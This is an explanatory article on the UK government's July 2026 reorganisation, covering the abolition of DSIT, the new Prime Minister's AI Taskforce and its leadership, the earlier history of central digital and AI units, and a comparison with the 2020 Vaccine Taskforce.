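# The UK Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and the July 2026 reorganisation of government

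## What did the government decide about AI in July 2026?

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is a unit at the centre of the British government that directs national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) and leads efforts to make AI routine across public services. Andy Burnham announced it on 21 July 2026, his first full day as Prime Minister. The same day he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that had led on AI since 2023. The centre of government took over responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

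DSIT no longer exists. The AI functions just listed went to the centre of government, and the rest of the department's work went to two other departments, one for business and one for culture.

### Ministers, officials and the centre

British central government consists of departments, each with a field such as health or defence, a budget and a staff of civil servants. A politician heads each one, usually with the title of secretary of state. Secretaries of state are the most senior ministers after the Prime Minister. Below them come two ranks of junior minister, as the Institute for Government's *Government ministers* sets out: ministers of state, and then parliamentary secretaries, whom most departments call parliamentary under-secretaries of state. (The Institute for Government is a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, and its name will come up often.)

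A department's most senior civil servant is its permanent secretary, who stays in post when governments change and normally answers to Parliament for the department's spending. The Cabinet Secretary, Dame Antonia Romeo, ranks above the permanent secretaries and advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that makes the government's collective decisions.

Two neighbouring organisations have traditionally served the Prime Minister. No. 10 Downing Street is the Prime Minister's own office, staffed by private secretaries, political advisers and policy and press staff. The Cabinet Office is a department with its own ministers. It dates from 1916, when the government set up a secretariat for the Cabinet. According to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet Office*, the department's core function is still to help the Prime Minister and the Cabinet coordinate the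 rest of government. It has also taken on many other jobs, which before July 2026 included civil service recruitment and pensions, security vetting, equality policy, tackling public sector fraud and running the government's car service.

### 20 to 24 July

According to the UK government's biography of Burnham, he returned to Parliament as member for Makerfield in June 2026 and was elected Labour leader on 16 July. On Monday 20 July the King accepted Sir Keir Starmer's resignation and appointed Burnham Prime Minister.

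Ministerial appointments began that day and continued through the week. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, left government. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists no new technology secretary. It lists Jonathan Reynolds as Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, a title that adds two of DSIT's three subjects to the old business and trade brief. Reynolds took the oath of office before the King on 21 July, according to the Privy Council's record (2026).

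Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, formally announced the changes on Burnham's behalf on Tuesday 21 July. She did so in a written ministerial statement, which is placed on Parliament's record without a speech or questions. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) gives the fullest account. The statement covered the end of DSIT, the new Taskforce and the new body that would contain it, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). Smith said the changes would take "practical effect from today" where possible.

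The government chose the Lords because the House of Commons had already risen for the summer. The Commons rose on 16 July, the Lords sat until 23 July, and both Houses were due back on 1 September, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). As a result, MPs could not question a minister in the chamber about the abolition of a department until six weeks after it happened.

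On 22 July the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, describing the reorganisation department by department. The government's stated reason for breaking up DSIT was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all industry, culture and public services. The first version of the fact sheet called the enlarged business department DBIST, which the government shortened to BIST on 27 July; the Institute for Government has used DBIST. The culture department, DCMS, regained the word "digital" in its name and took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services.

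Finally, on Friday 24 July, the government named Vallance as chair of the Taskforce, within days of his leaving office as a minister. It announced at the same time that Kanishka Narayan, the new Minister for Artificial Intelligence, would lead the Taskforce's work.

### Abolishing a department without a vote

Parliament did not vote on these changes before they took effect. The Prime Minister decides on such reorganisations, which officials call machinery-of-government changes. The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change* defines them as transfers of functions between ministers, or between a minister and a public body outside the departments.

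Acts of Parliament give most ministerial powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. The UK government's *Machinery of Government Changes* (2007) explains that any secretary of state can legally exercise these powers. A Prime Minister can therefore move a subject from one department to another by telling a different secretary of state to look after it. Some Acts name a particular office, such as the Minister for the Cabinet Office, and moving those powers takes a further legal step. Under the *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* (1975), the monarch, acting on ministers' advice, can make an Order in Council that transfers functions from one minister to another, or that dissolves a department and shares out its work.

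An order of this kind can come months after the change it formalises. Rishi Sunak's government announced DSIT in February 2023. The department had been working for about three months when the order that gave the new secretaries of state their legal footing, the *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023) order, came into force on 3 May. AI strategy probably needs even less formality, since it consists largely of officials advising ministers and involves few powers that an Act would have to confer.

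People have long argued about whether one person should have this much freedom. In 2007 the Public Administration Select Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, complained in *Machinery of Government Changes* that the Prime Minister "can effectively make almost any change at will". It asked for a stronger parliamentary safeguard because reorganisations can have far-reaching consequences and significant costs. White and Dunleavy (2010), in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, wanted to keep the power, which they saw as a useful way to meet new policy problems. They also saw it as a political tool, because the list of departments determines who sits in Cabinet and shows voters what a Prime Minister cares about. Nearly every new Prime Minister from 1950 to the time of their study had used it. It was therefore normal for Burnham to reorganise government, though abolishing one department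 and rebuilding the centre within two days of taking office is a lot to do at once.

### The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet

The government says the OPMC is meant to keep the centre focused on its top strategic priorities. The new office includes No. 10, the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and No. 10 North, a new base in Manchester for regional growth and devolution. The AI Taskforce sits alongside them. Romeo runs the OPMC as its senior official, and Louise Haigh is its political head. Her title, First Secretary of State, means she is senior to the other secretaries of state.

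The Institute for Government's Commission on the Centre of Government had already proposed the idea in 2024. It reported that No. 10 was "underpowered but compulsively involved in detail", and that the Cabinet Office had become "bloated and unfocused" and was failing at its main job. It recommended merging No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office in a single department and giving the management of the civil service to a separate one, as the Institute for Government's *Burnham’s OPMC creation follows IfG’s Commission on the Centre of Government recommendations* sets out again. The merged department would set direction and support the Prime Minister, and would leave to others any work they could manage. The Commission for Smart Government had made a similar proposal in 2021, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland already combine the functions of the two offices in one department.

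Hannah White, the institute's chief executive, called the decision "excellent news". But Burnham adopted the proposal only in part, because the Cabinet Office survives as a department. Part of it sits inside the OPMC, and a new OneGov Delivery Agency will run services such as recruitment and vetting at arm's length. Hannah Keenan, an associate director at the institute, told Markson (2026), in *Finally, an Office for the PM and Cabinet*, that abolishing the Cabinet Office would have forced the government to review everything it does and find a home for each function. With three bodies to choose from, she said, "you can dodge doing that", and she feared the OPMC would turn out to be a "rebranding exercise".

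The AI announcements already show some of the blur that worried her. The government said in its fact sheet of 22 July that responsibility for AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office, while its release of 24 July named the OPMC. Both can be true, because the core of the Cabinet Office is inside the OPMC, but the announcements leave it unclear which organisation now holds the institute.

The decision on AI also ran against the general direction of Burnham's programme, which was to move power and functions out of the centre. On 31 July the Cabinet agreed that central government must become "smaller and more strategic", with powers passing to mayors and councils (House of Lords Library, 2026). Several functions, including equality policy and the fraud authority, left the Cabinet Office in the July changes, while AI came in. Lord Bichard, a former permanent secretary who welcomed the OPMC, warned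 Markson about this kind of growth, in which a slim centre keeps acquiring tasks because no other department looks like the obvious owner. The case for making AI an exception has to be that it affects every department, so only the centre can drive it.

### What "attending Cabinet" means

Narayan will "attend Cabinet", according to the announcement of his appointment, but he is not a full member. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* counts 22 full members in Burnham's Cabinet. Five junior ministers, including Narayan, the chief secretary to the Treasury and the housing minister, attend its meetings without being members.

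Those who attend cabinet can contribute to the discussion and sit on cabinet committees, the smaller groups of ministers that deal with particular subjects. They don't have the final say in their own field. According to the Institute for Government, formal responsibility for decisions stays with the secretary of state in the attendee's department. Attendees also sit furthest from the Prime Minister and, except for the attorney general, earn less than full members.

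Narayan is a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office, where Haigh is the senior minister, and DBIST, where Reynolds is. Haigh and Reynolds are both full members of the Cabinet, and an AI decision that needs a secretary of state's authority would go to one of them.

For Narayan this was a promotion. He had been a parliamentary under-secretary at DSIT, the lowest rank of minister, since September 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). The gain for AI is harder to judge. Narayan said in the announcement of 24 July that AI was "now at the UK Cabinet's table", but it had already been part of the brief of Kendall, who was a full Cabinet member with a department to run. AI now has a minister at Cabinet with no other brief, but he has less authority there than Kendall had. The Institute for Government took his attendance as a sign that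 Burnham was treating AI as a strategic priority, but observed that this sat awkwardly with the abolition of DSIT.

### The Taskforce's remit

The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the release that named Vallance as chair, gives the fullest official description of the Taskforce's job. The Cabinet Office states the remit as "to transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country". It describes the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" as directing and implementing the government's AI strategy, and adds that the Taskforce will lead on AI adoption across the public sector.

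These are different kinds of work. Directing a strategy means deciding what the government as a whole should want from AI and settling disputes between departments about it. Leading adoption is closer to management, because it means getting hospitals, job centres and council offices to use particular tools every day, and the Cabinet Office does not run most of these places. Economic growth depends on companies that do not answer to any minister. The Cabinet Office cited the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as a model of an "empowered unit" with clear accountability to the Prime Minister, but that body had a much narrower task.

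Neither the July fact sheet nor the release two days later gave the Taskforce a budget, staff numbers, a target or a closing date. The fact sheet said a prime ministerial adviser on AI would support the Taskforce, but the release did not mention one.

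## Who was responsible for AI in government before July 2026?

When Burnham abolished it, DSIT was responsible for AI policy across the economy and for getting AI into the public sector. It had held the second responsibility for only two years. Until July 2024 most government technology teams sat in the Cabinet Office, and until 2023 the culture department led on digital policy and data ethics. No. 10 had also had its own data science team since 2020. Burnham's decision to run public-sector AI from the centre was partly a return to an older arrangement that senior officials had criticised because it left nobody clearly accountable.

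### The Government Digital Service and the office that split from it

GDS is the oldest of these teams and dates from 2011. It built and ran GOV.UK, the government's main website, along with other systems that departments share. It also set the rules departments had to follow when building their own online services.

In 2021 the Cabinet Office separated these two jobs and gave the second to a new Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). A review had recommended appointing a digital chief at permanent secretary level and urged the government to "add teeth to the centre", according to a later UK Government progress update. Scores of GDS staff moved to CDDO in about a month (Trendall, 2021, *Scores of GDS staff moved to new Central Digital and Data Office*). They took with them the Service Standard, a set of 14 rules that assessors apply to a public service at each stage of its development. GDS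 kept the building work. Both organisations were in the Cabinet Office, and CDDO set strategy for all departments and led the civil service's digital and data profession, according to Civil Service World's *All change for digital government*.

An AI tool needs usable data, modern computer systems and people who can buy and run it. GDS and CDDO were the units trying to supply these, although AI was not the main business of either.

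### An adviser on ethics becomes a delivery team

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which Theresa May's government announced in 2017, had AI in its remit from the start. In April 2018 ministers described a £9 million centre that would advise on "safe, ethical and innovative uses of data-driven technologies", according to the UK Government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018). After a consultation, ministers settled that November that it would look for gaps in regulation, agree good practice with industry and others, and advise the government on what action to take. The culture department sponsored the centre. Its chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the culture secretary and had to agree the yearly work programme with the department.

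Ministers meant this arrangement to be interim and planned to give the centre a basis in law, which many people who answered the consultation thought would strengthen its independence. The UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) reports that charities and academics questioned whether the centre could challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry. Some businesses complained instead that the plans put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation.

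The law never came. In September 2021 the data minister, John Whittingdale, announced that the centre's primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". For that job, Whittingdale said, it needed neither a basis in law nor its own reporting line to Parliament, as the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) records. There was a case for the change, since organisations that want to use data fairly often need practical help more than another set of principles. But a team whose job is to carry out government policy is poorly placed to criticise it. The advisory board of outside experts went two years later, when its members' terms ended. A minister explained that the centre would draw on a wider pool of expertise from within its own department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). (Parallel Parliament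 is a website that republishes parliamentary answers.)

According to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), its executive director told the board on 7 March 2023 that the centre had moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A minister later told Parliament that the centre still belonged to the culture department at the end of that month. The staff probably changed departments before the personnel records were updated.

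In February 2024 DSIT renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, to highlight its work on tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. UKAuthority reported that DSIT also dropped the separate branding of its Office for AI. The renamed unit had about 33 full-time equivalent staff that spring.

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 DSIT divided it among three teams, as the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) sets out. Work on responsible AI in the public sector went to GDS. A new AI Opportunities Unit took the work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems behave as their makers promise. The researchers who studied public attitudes joined a team on digital inclusion. DSIT reasoned that ethics specialists would do more good sitting next to the people rolling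 out the technology.

That may be right, but it made the work harder to see. In October 2025 an MP asked how many staff in GDS and elsewhere in DSIT were now doing the unit's old job. Ian Murray, the minister who replied, gave no number and said there was "no direct equivalence" between the old unit's functions and those of GDS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). A day earlier he had told Parliament that GDS now did part of the unit's work.

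### Data scientists in No. 10

Ben Warner, Boris Johnson's chief adviser on digital and data, set up a data science team in Downing Street in 2020, known as 10DS. Warner wanted the Prime Minister to have the best available evidence, according to Government Transformation's *Permission to go*. The team builds predictive models, advises on the evidence behind policies and tracks whether departments are delivering them. In July 2024 it had 21 full-time equivalent staff and a budget of £2.347 million for the year, according to a minister's answer quoted in Streetguide's *10 Downing Street* (2024).

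The team was also responsible for challenging departments' analysis, which worried the Institute for Government from the start. The institute's *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* cited its earlier research, which found that attempts to expose the weak points in a plan work best when the critic belongs to the same group as the planners, or at least identifies with it. Criticism from outside tends to make people defensive, and relations between Johnson's No. 10 and the departments were already bad. Any small unit at the centre that tries to change how a large department works faces the same difficulty.

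The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) grew out of this team. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, launched it in November 2023 to build AI tools inside government instead of buying them all from suppliers. It began with 30 technical experts. They worked under Laura Gilbert, the founding director of the No. 10 data science team (Bew, 2024, *Welcome to the i.AI*). Its first open-source product was Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants. The idea came from a civil servant at an event that the No. 10 team hosted.

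The Cabinet Office and Downing Street housed the incubator jointly. In February 2024 Dowden announced 40 more posts and plans to spend £110 million on using AI in public services (Imperial College London, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial*). By September 2024 the incubator still had only 43 staff against a target of 70 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). Its *About us* page later gave the number as about 60.

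### DSIT without the digital teams

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, nine months before Dowden launched the incubator. It took over science and innovation from the old business and energy department, and digital policy from the culture department. In the UK Government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), Sunak argued that science and technology had become central to the economy and daily life, and that a dedicated department would bring greater focus. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, was among DSIT's first senior officials.

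The Institute for Government understood why digital policy had belonged to the culture department, since most entertainment and news now arrives electronically. But it thought such an economically important subject was an odd fit for one of the less economic ministries, and that culture might get more attention if it did not have to compete with the needs of start-ups. Both points are relevant to Burnham's decision to give the department a digital brief again.

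One of the six priority outcomes Sunak gave DSIT was to put public services, including the NHS and schools, "at the forefront of innovation". The department had few means of doing this, because GDS and CDDO stayed in the Cabinet Office. Sunak's government later set up a team to build AI tools for the state, and put it outside DSIT too. DSIT therefore handled AI in the economy, while the Cabinet Office and No. 10 handled AI in the state. An exception was the 2023 taskforce on advanced AI models, the forerunner of AISI, which reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

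### The transfer of July 2024

Labour had signalled before the general election that it would change this. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, learned of it in access talks, the confidential pre-election meetings between civil servants and the opposition. Starmer announced on 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after taking office, that GDS, CDDO and i.AI would leave the Cabinet Office for DSIT. He wanted to put the delivery of digital services and the "levers to drive public and private sector innovation" in a single department, according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024). DSIT would become "the digital centre of government". The No. 10 data science team did not move.

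DSIT's ministers and senior officials took over supervision on 1 September, although Starmer had said the changes would take effect immediately. When Little described the process to MPs in January 2025, the budgets were due to move on 1 April and the staff on 1 June, more than ten months after the announcement. Little called this the "relatively straightforward" part and expected more trouble from the underlying technical systems.

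The fullest explanation of the transfer comes from that hearing, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, a group of MPs that examines whether public money has been well spent, was following up a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The auditors had found the arrangements for AI in government complex and short on accountability. Little told MPs that the transfer was partly a response to these findings, because it created a single place in government for technology and AI.

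Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, gave two more reasons for handling public-sector and private-sector AI together. Companies and public bodies face many of the same problems with AI, such as how to treat people fairly and how to be open about what a system does, so the same experts and guidance can serve both. The government is also a very large customer, and Munby said that if it buys AI badly, it directly holds back the British AI industry it is trying to build.

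The second argument seems stronger. Departments can share guidance fairly easily, but a buyer's decisions shape a market even when no one intends them to, so the people responsible for the industry need some influence over those decisions. The July 2026 changes weakened that influence by putting AI adoption at the centre of government and innovation under the business department.

Munby told the committee that with the transfer, "like any organisational change, you also lose something." DSIT now had the digital teams, but the Cabinet Office still ran civil service reform and skills, and a department needs more than new software to change how it works. On balance, Munby thought the loss was worth it to have "one throat to choke", meaning one organisation to blame when things went wrong, because AI was moving so fast and experts were so scarce.

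### The digital centre of government

Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, presented the new arrangement as a way to improve public services. He told the Lords Science and Technology Committee that November, in the session *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), that British services had fallen behind those of other countries because of 14 years of too little investment and reform. He said the average adult spends a week and a half each year on government bureaucracy. Kyle had just taken on the websites and computer systems of the whole government, and the committee's chair, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, asked whether the other areas of science and technology in his department would get any attention. He assured her that they would.

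In January 2025 DSIT published a review of the state of digital government and a plan for improving it. Kyle told Parliament that the failure to adopt new technology cost the taxpayer £45 billion a year. Nearly half of central government services still relied on methods such as phone calls and paper forms. The driver licensing agency processed 45,000 letters a day. A person managing a long-term disability had to deal with more than 40 services across nine organisations. More than half of the government's technology budget went to outside firms and short-term contractors.

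The plan covered much more than AI. It promised services that work together across organisations, better pay and training for digital staff, and changes to how the Treasury funds technology. It also promised a unit to build AI and put it into public services. Munby defended this breadth at the hearing, arguing that a separate AI strategy would achieve little if the government could not hire the right people, buy well or fund projects sensibly.

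To carry out the plan, DSIT merged GDS, CDDO and i.AI into one organisation. It added the Geospatial Commission, which worked on location data, and the part of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit that dealt with the public sector. The merged body kept the name Government Digital Service. DSIT also began recruiting a chief digital officer at second permanent secretary level, one rank below the head of a department.

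This undid the 2021 split after less than four years. Ministers and officials gave much the same reason for both changes, that the centre lacked authority over departments. In 2021 they tried to strengthen it by separating the people who set the rules from the people who built the services, and in 2025 by putting them back together. This gives some reason to doubt that the arrangement of the units was ever the main problem, since a department that doesn't want to replace an old computer system can resist one central body about as well as two.

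According to a 2025 job advertisement on TechSpark, the new GDS had an AI Group that brought together i.AI and a Public Sector AI Adoption Unit under a Government Chief AI Officer. Formally, DSIT therefore had a senior official whose job was to get AI into public services.

But responsibility was never quite in one place. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, chaired a group of ministers that oversaw the digital programme. Munby welcomed this arrangement because it brought several Cabinet members and the Treasury into the work. Jobsgopublic's *Public Sector AI Lead* shows that the incubator's "Big Bets", a programme of flagship AI products for the public, reported to both DSIT and No. 10. The programme's lead had to choose projects that matched the Prime Minister's priorities and work on them with the No. 10 data science team, the policy unit and the delivery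 unit. So the centre kept a good deal of influence over public-sector AI after the teams had left it.

### The Prime Minister's AI adviser

No. 10 also had a dedicated AI adviser. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had drawn up the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations Starmer's government took up in January 2025. According to the Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*, he then became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, and his job was to form a team across No. 10 and DSIT and push the plan forward. Clifford left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons.

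Jade Leung replaced him that August. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Leung was the chief technology officer of AISI and had previously led governance work at OpenAI. She kept her job at the institute and divided her time between it and No. 10. She reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The Prime Minister now had an adviser who worked with the most advanced models every week. But an adviser has no department and cannot instruct one, and Leung did the job part-time.

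### A vacancy in the Cabinet Office

In the last weeks of Starmer's government, the Cabinet Office was recruiting its own AI innovation director, on a salary of up to £163,000. Dunton (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, that the director would be responsible for "championing, coordinating and tracking" AI adoption across departments. The post was part of Future Civil Service, a reform programme that Romeo had set up as Cabinet Secretary. The director would report to Jerome Glass, the programme's director-general, and work closely with Romeo and Leung.

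The director's duties went well beyond pay and skills, the usual concerns of a reform team. The director would write an AI strategy for the civil service as an organisation and work out how AI would affect its future size. The director would also bring the government's existing AI projects into one programme, track their results and help decide which to stop and which to expand. Jobsgopublic's *AI Innovation Director, Future Civil Service* also lists setting up "priority AI taskforces" among the duties. The director would inherit a "small, but high-performing team" for this work.

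Much of this overlapped with the work of the AI Group in GDS, which was still part of DSIT. The Cabinet Office expected the director to work with DSIT, so it was not openly trying to take over DSIT's role. But two years after giving up its digital teams so that one department could take charge, it was hiring someone to coordinate AI across the civil service. Romeo wrote in the applicant pack that the director would bring the civil service's approach to AI into "a clear, single strategy", which suggests she did not think it had one.

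Applications for the director post closed on 13 July, eight days before Burnham abolished DSIT and put Romeo in charge of the OPMC. The Cabinet Office had planned the interviews for the week of 17 August, after the abolition of the department the new director was supposed to work with. Responsibility for AI had therefore begun to move back towards the centre under Romeo before Burnham arrived.

Of the five units in this history, only the No. 10 data science team had the same home in 2023 and 2025.

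| Unit | Home in 2023 | Home in 2025 | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office | DSIT | Builds GOV.UK and other shared systems; from January 2025 also sets digital strategy and standards |
| Central Digital and Data Office | Cabinet Office | DSIT, as part of GDS | Set digital strategy and standards; led the digital profession |
| Incubator for Artificial Intelligence | Cabinet Office and No. 10, from November | DSIT, as part of GDS | Builds AI tools for government |
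| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Culture department, then DSIT | Three separate teams in DSIT | Advised on data and AI ethics; later helped organisations adopt AI responsibly |
| No. 10 data science team | No. 10 | No. 10 | Gives the Prime Minister data and evidence |

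## Who runs the Taskforce, and does the Vaccine Taskforce model fit it?

Lord Vallance chairs the Taskforce, Kanishka Narayan leads it as minister, and Ollie Ilott, a director general (the civil service rank just below permanent secretary), runs it day to day. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's appointment on 10 August, about three weeks after Burnham created the Taskforce.

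The Cabinet Office set out most of the reporting lines in July. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, while Vallance reports separately to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce sits with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in the OPMC, but the Cabinet Office did not say that the Taskforce reports to her.

| Person | Position | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
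| Lord Vallance | Chair of the Taskforce | The Prime Minister |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister leading the Taskforce | Haigh in the Cabinet Office, Jonathan Reynolds in DBIST |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general running the Taskforce | Romeo and Narayan |
| Dame Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary and senior official of the OPMC | The Prime Minister |
| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State and political head of the OPMC | The Prime Minister |

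Jade Leung, Starmer's adviser on AI, became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). It is unclear whether Burnham also has a general adviser on AI, or whether Leung's new post replaced the advisory post that the government promised in July.

The Taskforce's size and budget are also unclear. The Cabinet Office's July announcement included no terms of reference, which would normally set out what such a body can decide for itself, so the best guide to what each person can decide is the office they hold.

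### What each of them can decide

Vallance has the best access to Burnham and the least formal power. He stopped being a minister on 22 July, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*, and became chair two days later. Because he is no longer a minister, he cannot use a secretary of state's legal powers or give departments orders, but he can propose a direction and take disputes straight to Burnham. That access is very useful while Burnham is interested in AI, but would be much less useful if he lost interest.

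Vallance was a professor of medicine at University College London and later ran research and development at the drug company GSK, according to The Stack. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and science minister from July 2024. He therefore knows industry and Whitehall well, but he did not train in AI. The government gave him a second job on the same day, as chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a regional development scheme.

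Narayan, the MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, was the junior minister for AI and online safety until July. He called his invitation to attend Cabinet a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). He can direct the Taskforce's officials and settle matters that Haigh or Reynolds leaves to him, but he cannot make the health secretary buy an AI tool.

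Narayan's post spans two departments, which makes him the main formal link between AI adoption and innovation policy. Munby had wanted to keep the two together, but the July changes separated them. Cat Little, formerly the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, provides a personal link as well. She is moving to DBIST for a five-year term, as the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little appointed as new Permanent Secretary* (2026) announced in September. The disadvantage of Narayan's post is that he has two bosses with different priorities, and two departments competing for his time.

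Romeo manages the civil servants. She can decide which officials work on AI, and she can press the permanent secretaries of other departments to take it seriously. But they each answer to Parliament for their own department's spending, so she cannot simply tell them what to buy. She also has to run the rest of the OPMC.

Ilott is the person most likely to work full time on the Taskforce. According to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he was a researcher at the Institute for Government before he joined the civil service in 2017 to work on Brexit. During the pandemic he worked on strategy in the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, which was separate from the Vaccine Taskforce. He later ran the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office and became the founding director of AISI. In August 2025 DSIT made him interim director general for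 AI, in charge of both AISI and the work on AI opportunities.

The official who ran much of AI policy at DSIT now runs the Taskforce. This probably spared the government months of delay, because he already knew the staff and the work. It also suggests that less changed than the abolition of a whole department implies.

### Where the lines of authority meet

A director general normally reports to a minister, who decides policy, and to a more senior official, who manages the people and the money. It is therefore ordinary for Ilott to report to both Narayan and Romeo, and civil servants know how to work with this arrangement.

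Vallance's separate reporting line to the Prime Minister is less usual. Suppose he wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on hospitals, while Narayan wanted it to help small businesses. Ilott would have instructions from his minister, but his chair could argue the opposite case to Burnham. Only Burnham could settle the disagreement, because Vallance answers to nobody else. Haigh might try to mediate as political head of the OPMC, but the Cabinet Office gave her no stated authority over either side. This matters little while the two men agree, and Narayan warmly welcomed Vallance's appointment, but it would matter if one of them left or money became short.

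It is less clear who is responsible for AI adoption. In July the UK government said that the Cabinet Office would lead on adoption across the civil service, and two days later that the Taskforce would lead on it across the public sector. Dunton had already reported that Romeo's reform programme was recruiting a director to coordinate and track adoption. GDS, which moved to the culture department, also has a chief AI officer, Kalbir Sohi, who came from Spotify and whose job includes testing AI tools and extending them across government. Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* called this the most senior AI leadership role in the public sector. The July announcements did not specify who decides if Ilott, Sohi and the new director disagree about which tools to back.

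### What Vallance and Bingham did in 2020

The government compares the Taskforce to the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Covid-19 vaccines for the UK. The comparison rests partly on Vallance. When it announced his appointment, the Cabinet Office said he was best known for "his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and credited him with "delivering the UK's vaccination programme".

This gives Vallance too much credit. He founded the Vaccine Taskforce, but Kate Bingham, a life sciences investor, chaired it while it chose and bought the vaccines. The NHS ran the vaccination programme in England, which was a separate operation.

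He still played an important part. In January 2020, as chief scientific adviser, he was already discussing mRNA vaccines, then unproven, with people in universities and industry. By March he and the chief medical officer had secured a £30 million fund, part of which paid for vaccine work at Oxford. The *Opening statement on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), written for the public inquiry into the pandemic, says he then saw that the health department was too stretched to develop vaccines as well. He assembled a board of experts, including Bingham, which first met formally on 3 April. When it became clear that experts without the power to make decisions would achieve little, he won support across Whitehall for a proper taskforce.

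A lawyer for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) said that the head of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, had asked Vallance about a taskforce in late March, but credited Vallance with the idea that followed. The reviewer whom Bingham brought in that June also called Vallance the founder in *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020). The government officially launched the Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April.

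Bingham became chair on 5 May, so Vallance did not run the Vaccine Taskforce while it was signing contracts. According to DSIT, he gave only "ad hoc advice on specific matters when asked" from then on, though he kept some formal ties. In December 2020 auditors still listed the chief scientific adviser, Vallance's post, as chair of the expert board. Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Vallance and the vaccines minister asked him that month to succeed her.

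One of the Vaccine Taskforce's expert advisers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the body Vallance had brought together at first risked becoming a "talking shop", and that it gained a clear mission only with Bingham and Dix. This is one person's first impression, and Vallance had himself concluded that the experts needed an organisation behind them. It is still relevant to his new job, because in 2020 he was very good at seeing that a body was needed and getting others to agree to it, but somebody else then ran it. In 2026 he chairs the AI Taskforce, while Ilott is responsible for running it.

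Bingham had direct access to the Prime Minister and ran the Vaccine Taskforce's daily work. DSIT listed several reasons for its success, including a "full-time, expert leader" with the power to make decisions quickly. The AI Taskforce splits that role between a chair, who has access to Burnham but also has another job, and a director general, who runs the work but reports to others.

### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

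The Vaccine Taskforce also had overlapping lines of authority. It belonged to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), but its chair reported to the Prime Minister, not to BEIS. Another official was responsible for its performance and reported to the BEIS accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for the department's money. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that BEIS appointed this official in June 2020 but did not settle the details of the job until November. By then the Vaccine Taskforce had signed contracts for five vaccines. The overlapping lines around Vallance and Narayan are therefore not enough to make the new body fail. Bingham's organisation coped with a similar arrangement, though large amounts of money and a deadline helped it do so.

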